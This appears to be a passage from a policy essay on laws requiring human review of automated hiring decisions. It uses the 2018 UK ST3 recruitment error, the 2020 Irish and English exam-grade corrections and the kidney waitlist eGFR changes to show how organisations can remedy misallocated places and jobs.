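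The employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer facing 450 hours of appeals, as in the earlier example, might argue that this is too much. The provider must give employers instructions for monitoring the system and reviewing its decisions. The law also voids contract clauses that make either party pay for the other's discrimination, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

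The state attorney general had to adopt detailed rules by 1 January, and they were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. His office promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind the office, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and applicants can't sue under it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

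**Connecticut** passed a law in May 2026 that focuses on disclosure. Since 1 October 2026, an employer there can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of AI. Starting a year later, employers must tell applicants about automated tools. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the employment rules don't require risk assessments or internal governance.

Since January 2026, **Illinois** has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even unintentionally. The law also requires employers to notify applicants, but it doesn't require a human reviewer.

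### Assigning a reviewer or proving that she catches mistakes

| Rule | Start | Human review | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | December 2027 | Trained overseer with authority | Tests of the system by the provider |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due December 2026 | Human decides whether to close accounts | Evaluation at least every two years |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Trained reviewer considers primary evidence on request | Records showing compliance |
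| California SB 947 | July 2027 | Human corroborates a dismissal | Employer's proof of compliance if challenged |
| Connecticut | October 2026 and 2027 | None | None |
| Illinois | January 2026 | None | None |

None of these rules requires an employer to measure how many mistakes its reviewer catches. The Platform Work Directive comes closest, because it requires platforms to examine how their automated decisions affect workers. Colorado's ban on defaulting to the system's output covers how the reviewer behaves, but Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* describes the records in the August draft rules as a way to prove that the review happened. A reviewer could meet that standard and still miss nearly all of the 130 suitable people.

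California's privacy rules could make a weak reviewer valuable to an employer, because the employer avoids the rules if she meets the conditions for human involvement. Employers in New York City can similarly avoid the city's bias-audit law by saying that recruiters make the decisions. A regulator can check the reviewer's training and authority on paper, but would need to see her at work to know whether she considers each case.

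Illinois lets employers decide how to prevent discrimination and holds them liable if they fail. An employer there gains nothing from a reviewer who catches no errors, so it has a reason to check whether its reviewers catch them. This incentive applies only to errors that fall more heavily on a protected group. It also depends on someone noticing the pattern, which is hard for applicants who see only their own rejections.

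Liability can also discourage testing, since a test that finds bias may later help a plaintiff. Employers can respond by testing less or by having lawyers run the tests and keep the results confidential. California's civil rights rules reduce the incentive to test less, because an employer that did no testing may have a weaker defence.

Legislators could go further and require large deployers to test reviewers with planted errors, or against a random sample of rejected applicants, and report the results to a regulator. An employer with 20 applicants would have too few cases for such a test to mean much. The AI system's provider could pool results from many small employers, but the pooled results would show how well reviewers do on average, not whether a particular employer's recruiter does her job. For small employers, a regulator may be able to enforce only rules on reviewers' time, training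 and authority.

The applicant with the misread certificate would have different protection in different places. In Colorado from January 2027, she could ask the employer to correct the date and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the rejection. Illinois's AI rules would give her a claim only if such mistakes fell more heavily on a protected group. In the EU, she can already use data protection law to have the date corrected, but regulators can't enforce the duties in Articles 14 and 26 against the employer or the provider until December 2027.

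## How can an error be corrected once the place or the money has gone to someone else?

An employer can correct a misread certificate date in a minute. But if the right date would have put the applicant among the 100 selected, someone else now has her place and may have resigned from another job to take it. Correcting the selection can therefore affect people whose records were right.

### How one wrong ranking spreads

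Many centralised admissions and recruitment schemes use a method called deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant proposes to her first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Anyone rejected proposes to her next choice, and an employer can drop someone it was keeping if a better applicant proposes. The matches become final when nobody has another proposal to make. No applicant and employer would then both prefer each other to their existing matches.

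Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy are competing for jobs at X, Y and Z, which have one opening each. Ana and Ben want X most, then Y, then Z. Cy wants Y, then X, then Z. Y ranks them Ana, Cy, Ben, and Z will take anyone. X should rank them Ana, Ben, Cy, but a data error makes it rank them Ben, Ana, Cy.

| Round | With X's wrong ranking | With X's correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben propose to X, which keeps Ben. Cy proposes to Y, which keeps him. | Ana and Ben propose to X, which keeps Ana. Cy proposes to Y, which keeps him. |
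| 2 | Ana proposes to Y, which keeps her and drops Cy. | Ben proposes to Y, which prefers Cy and rejects Ben. |
| 3 | Cy proposes to X, which prefers Ben and rejects Cy. | Ben proposes to Z, which takes him. |
| 4 | Cy proposes to Z, which takes him. | – |
| Result | Ben X, Ana Y, Cy Z | Ana X, Cy Y, Ben Z |

X's mistake concerned only Ana and Ben, but all three people got the wrong job. Cy was last on X's list with or without the mistake, but he lost the job at Y because X wrongly rejected Ana and she took it. His own file contains no error, so he has no reason to suspect that one affected him.

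Swapping Ana and Ben would not be enough, because Ben would then have the job at Y, although Y prefers Cy and Cy prefers Y to Z. X could also create a second job, so that Ben stays, Ana joins him and Cy moves up to Y. None of the three loses anything, but X pays for an extra employee and Z is left with nobody.

### Who bears the cost of each remedy

| Remedy | Who bears most of the cost | When it is too late |
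|---|---|---|
| Rerun the whole selection | People who gained from the error, and everyone who has to wait | Once people have started work or given up other offers |
| Add places | The employer or funder | When there is no room or money left |
| Give priority for the next opening | Future applicants | When the person can no longer use the place, or no opening comes |
| Reconsider the person | The staff who do the review | When no place is left to offer |
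| Pay compensation | The employer or funder | After the legal deadline for a claim |

A rerun or a priority list puts much of the burden of correcting the organisation's mistake on other applicants. Suppose the employer with 100 places reserves 30 of next year's for people it wrongly rejected this year. If 200 suitable people apply next year, even a perfect system will have to turn away 130 of them instead of 100, and the extra 30 will probably never learn why they were rejected.

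Reconsideration gives a person a new decision but does not itself provide a place, so it usually has to be combined with one of the other remedies. It works best while a place or money is still available. For example, the cancelled humanities grants could be restored partly because a court had stopped the agency from giving the money to others.

### Withdrawing 1,500 job offers

The UK's Royal College of Physicians (RCP) coordinated recruitment to 24 medical specialties for doctors entering their third year of specialist training, known as ST3. In spring 2018, it ranked many candidates wrongly. Its *Update on the re-running of the ST3 offers process* explains that staff moved interview marks from one spreadsheet to another but did not copy a formula all the way through, which mixed up the marks from different parts of the interview. Staff had checked the marks, but against the first spreadsheet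 instead of the second.

The RCP became aware of the error on 3 May, according to its *Apology for an error affecting ST3 medical specialty recruitment* (2018). According to MediBuddy's *ST3 job offers* (2018), a blog post by an exam-preparation company, a few applicants had noticed that their mark sheets didn't match their scores in the recruitment system. This is plausible, since the applicants could see both, but a company blog is weak evidence.

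The next day the RCP withdrew the offers and announced a rerun. The RCP had no sign of an error in the rankings for clinical oncology and intensive care medicine, but it included them in the rerun because many of their applicants had also applied to the other specialties and were in Cy's position.

Up to 1,500 doctors lost their offers, and some had already acted on them. One told the BBC (*Junior doctors' job offers withdrawn after blunder*) that he had taken out a loan to work on his house and turned down other jobs. Another had ended talks with other employers. HCSA (2018), a hospital doctors' union, thought it would have been simplest to honour the original offers where possible. This would have protected both men, but unless extra posts were created, doctors whom the RCP had ranked too low would not have got the jobs they should have had.

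The RCP also had to decide which preferences to use. It first planned to let everyone revise their choices, because a doctor offered her third choice might now want to keep it. It then decided to start with the preferences recorded on 4 May and let candidates review them once offers began. This let it send the first new offers on 10 May instead of 14 May, according to the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh (2018).

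RCP's *ST3 offers revised scores and ranks now available* reports that about half of the revised rankings were within two places of the originals. By the end of May, everyone with an original offer had a post, and 39 other doctors had received offers, according to Dacre and Goddard's *ST3 offers update*. Some people still ended up with a post they wanted less. In Wales, officials promised to see whether they had room to keep doctors whose new offers were worse, according to Gething's *Written Statement* (2018) to the Welsh parliament.

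A rerun was possible because the jobs didn't start until August. Rerunning the allocation doesn't always move many people. In 2013, after a scanning error in a test for new doctors, officials reassessed 7,535 job allocations and changed 148 (2 percent), according to MDDUS's *Exam marking error “won’t happen again”* (2013). An organisation that has everyone's preferences can calculate the new result before it withdraws any offers. If only a few people would lose their jobs, it may be better to find extra posts for them.

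### Adding places for students

Ireland corrected an error in its 2020 school grades by adding college places. The pandemic had stopped that year's Leaving Certificate, the country's final school exam, so the education department adjusted teachers' grade estimates with a statistical model. The model estimated the strength of each class partly from its earlier exam results. It should have used three core subjects and each student's two best other subjects, but one of its 50,000 lines of code made it use the two weakest instead.

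Polymetrika, the contractor that wrote the code, found this error. Department staff then found a second, and the American testing organisation ETS found a third when the department asked it to check the code, according to Irish parliamentary records (Oireachtas, 2020).

The department issued corrected results on 3 October, 26 days after the original ones, raising 6,870 grades for 6,100 students (Department of Education and Skills, *Statement from the Minister for Education Norma Foley TD*, 2020). On 8 October, 485 applicants received new college offers, and colleges added places so that these applicants could start that year. The education minister told the Oireachtas that students who accepted better offers would free places for others, much as Cy could move up once Ana had left Y.

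Another 7,943 grades were too high, according to The Irish Times' *Almost 8,000 higher Leaving Cert grades issued in error*. The department let them stand because the students were not to blame, and because Ireland doesn't normally lower a grade when someone else's appeal shows it was too high. This was fair to those students, but others may have lost places to them. A student whose grades were correct wouldn't have been among the 6,100, even if someone with an inflated grade had taken her place.

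The fault in England's A-level grades was easy to see, because schools could compare the grades that Ofqual's algorithm produced with the ones they had submitted. The results came out on 13 August 2020, and four days later Ofqual gave every student the higher of the two grades. Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, acknowledged that expecting schools to appeal against wrong grades had put a burden on teachers. The universities minister, Donelan (2020), wrote that an appeals process could not reasonably resolve all the unfairness.

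About 160,000 students got higher grades. Most already had their first choice of university, but roughly 15,000 now met the conditions of a first-choice university that had rejected them, according to the admissions service UCAS (2020). The medical courses some of them wanted were already full. The government lifted its limits on student numbers and paid for some of the extra teaching. Universities agreed to offer a different course or a place the following year if they had no room (UK Government, *Action agreed to support students into preferred universities*). Students who had accepted a place in the meantime could keep it.

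By 11 September, 87 percent of these students had a place at their first-choice university, their backup or a comparable one, and fewer than 10 percent had no place, according to UCAS's *Students supported to return to preferred choices* (2020).

The new grades also had faults. Ten days before the reversal, Ofqual's head, Collier (2020), had told universities that using schools' grades unadjusted would raise the share of A* and A grades by about 12 percentage points. She warned that this would be unfair because schools had estimated grades in different ways. Nobody's grade went down, but students from cautious schools were now competing with students from generous ones. Places deferred to 2021 could also leave fewer for that year's applicants, unless universities expanded again.

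### Giving back time in a queue

When an error put some kidney patients in the United States too low in the transplant queue, the remedy was to move them up. Patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls below a set level. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that formulas that included race could overestimate the kidney function of Black patients, who therefore joined the queue later.

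The formula was working as designed, so no single record looked wrong. The correction came after specialists questioned the formula itself. Two medical societies set up a task force in 2020, and it recommended leaving race out of the formula.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned the old race-inclusive formulas in July 2022. The ban helped new patients but did not restore the waiting time that patients already on the list had lost. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes the second step, which began in January 2023. Every transplant hospital had a year to check its list, notify its patients and backdate the waiting time of the Black patients affected.

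By the end of that year, 13,528 patients had received extra waiting time, typically 1.7 years, and all 230 transplant programmes had confirmed that they had checked their lists (Howell, 2024, *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*). A later study linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients*.

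Hooper Lundy's *Corrections to Race-Based Kidney Function Estimates* (2026) reports that the study found no reduction in access for other racial or ethnic groups. Unless the supply of kidneys grows, someone must still wait longer when another patient moves up. The delay is spread over a very long list, so each person's share may be too small to measure.

Restoring lost waiting time came too late for some patients. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covers 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Only 109 of them got waiting time back. Nine had died, 26 had left the waiting list and 26 had already received a transplant. The other 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

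### When nobody can say who lost the place

In these four cases, officials could recalculate a mark, a grade or a date and name at least some of the people affected. The employer with 1,000 applicants has a harder problem, because no single fault explains its 30 misallocated places. If the 130 suitable people it turned away have equal claims, each has lost

30/130 = about 23 percent of a place.

Suppose a place is worth $10,000 more to each of them than whatever they did instead. The 30 mistakes then cost suitable applicants $300,000 in total. What they get back depends on the rule a court or employer uses:

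| Rule | Each of the 130 receives | The employer provides |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full compensation for everyone | $10,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Compensation only for those who would probably have got a place | Nothing | Nothing |
| Compensation for the lost chance | $2,308 | $300,000 |
| A new draw | A 23% chance of a place | 30 places |

Under the second rule, an applicant has to show that her chance of getting a place was above 50 percent, and none can. The employer therefore pays nothing, although it certainly misallocated 30 places. Only compensation for the lost chance makes the total payment equal to the loss.

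Courts have sometimes awarded compensation for a lost chance. In the English case *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman was one of 50 finalists competing for 12 theatre engagements. The organiser didn't give her a reasonable opportunity to attend the final interview. She couldn't prove that she would have won, but the Court of Appeal upheld her award of £100.

A new draw among the 130 gives each person the same 23 percent chance, but 30 people get a whole job and the other 100 get nothing. For someone who still needs work, 23 percent of a job's value in cash may be a poor substitute for a chance at the job. Someone who has since found a better job would prefer the money. If 40 of the 130 have moved on and don't enter, the others' chances rise to 33 percent. A draw makes most sense soon after the mistake, if the employer can provide 30 jobs. After a year or two, money is more useful to more people.

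Both remedies depend on somebody knowing who the 130 are. Only about half of the 155 people the reviewer flagged in the earlier examples are suitable, so the employer should interview them all before it pays anyone or holds a draw. At an hour each, the interviews would take 155 hours.

The employer also has to contact the people affected instead of waiting for claims. If only the six or seven suitable people who appealed claimed compensation, the employer would pay about $15,000 for a $300,000 loss.

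### People already in post

US courts have faced the same conflict between people wrongly turned away and people already in the jobs. In *Franks v. Bowman Transportation* (1976), a trucking company had refused to hire Black applicants as long-distance drivers because of their race. The Supreme Court held that those who later got the job should normally receive seniority dating back to their original application. Seniority can affect who gets the better routes and who is laid off first, so the ruling moved them ahead of some drivers who had done nothing wrong.

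Chief Justice Warren Burger objected to making innocent employees bear the burden of the company's discrimination, and thought money from the company would usually be fairer. The majority accepted that existing employees might have to share that burden. Without backdated seniority, someone refused a job in 1970 and hired in 1976 would stay six years behind the people hired instead.

Under *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), once the government has shown that an employer regularly discriminated, the court presumes that each affected applicant was rejected because of it. The employer must then show that it had a lawful reason for rejecting her, such as a lack of qualifications. Someone who never applied can also receive a remedy, but she must prove that she would have applied if not for the discrimination.

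The Court recognised that there might be more victims than vacancies, and left trial judges to weigh the victims' claims. In *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), eight firefighters had lost a fair chance at two promotions, and the trial judge awarded each of them the value of a whole promotion. A federal appeals court held that the judge should have divided the value of two promotions among the eight.

Neither Supreme Court decision ordered an employer to dismiss anyone. Courts generally prefer to give a victim the next suitable vacancy, and can make the employer pay her the difference in earnings until then. This protects people who have come to depend on the jobs they hold, but the victim may have to wait years.

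These rules apply only to unlawful discrimination, so an applicant whose certificate the software misread by chance couldn't rely on them. An employer could still follow them voluntarily by leaving current employees in their jobs, offering her the next vacancy and counting her service from the date she should have started.

### Fixing the fault and checking earlier decisions

Giving one applicant a place doesn't help the others affected by the same fault. Suppose an employer discovers that its software has been reading blank right-to-work fields as "no" for a year. In each of 12 rounds, the fault affected 20 of the 1,000 applicants, or 240 people in all. If they were typical applicants, about 24 of them would have received places that went to other people.

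To find the 24, the employer should correct the fault and rerun each round with the data and software version it used at the time. If it uses a newer model, it won't be able to tell which results changed because of the fault. It should rerun the whole round, not only the 20 affected files, because someone like Cy, whose own file was unaffected, may also have lost a place.

This is possible only if the records still exist. Deleting applications soon after the deadline for complaints protects privacy, but it makes a fault discovered a year later impossible to trace. At the hospital with 274 eligible kidney patients, missing records prevented more people from getting waiting time back than death, delisting and earlier transplants combined. When an employer has lost the record, offering the applicant a new interview would be fairer than treating the gap as proof that she lost nothing.

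Someone other than the people who made the mistake should test the repair. For Ireland's 2021 results, ETS rebuilt the model in a different programming language and a British research organisation checked the code, according to the OECD's *Implementation of Ireland’s Leaving Certificate 2020-21* (2023). Two teams writing separate code are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, but both will reproduce any error in the design.

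Other organisations may need to hear about the fault too. Tech Newsday's *England and Wales anesthetist recruitment marred by computer errors* (2023) describes how, three years after the RCP's spreadsheet error, recruiters for anaesthetics posts wrongly told candidates they were "unappointable", again after problems with spreadsheets. A candidate had emailed the recruiters about a possible error. HEE's *Anaesthetics Recruitment Significant Incident Final Report* (2021) blamed failures in the system rather than individuals, and recommended sharing the lessons from the review with other recruitment teams.

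A provider of screening software has even more reason to do this, because the same fault may affect all its customers. It must also correct the wrongful rejections in its training data, or a retrained model may learn the mistake again.

The people affected need to know early, even if the organisation can't yet tell them everything. The RCP wrote to its candidates just before five o'clock on the Friday of a holiday weekend, before it knew who would lose their job. It admitted that the timing was bad but argued that waiting three days would have been worse, because people were making important decisions.

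Ireland's education department sent a text message to every student, including those whose grades hadn't changed, so nobody had to wonder whether they were affected. The employer with the right-to-work fault should also write to all 240 people, not just the 24 who would have received places. The other 216 lost nothing in that round, but they may be applying to other employers that use the same software, and the letter would let them know to fill in the field.
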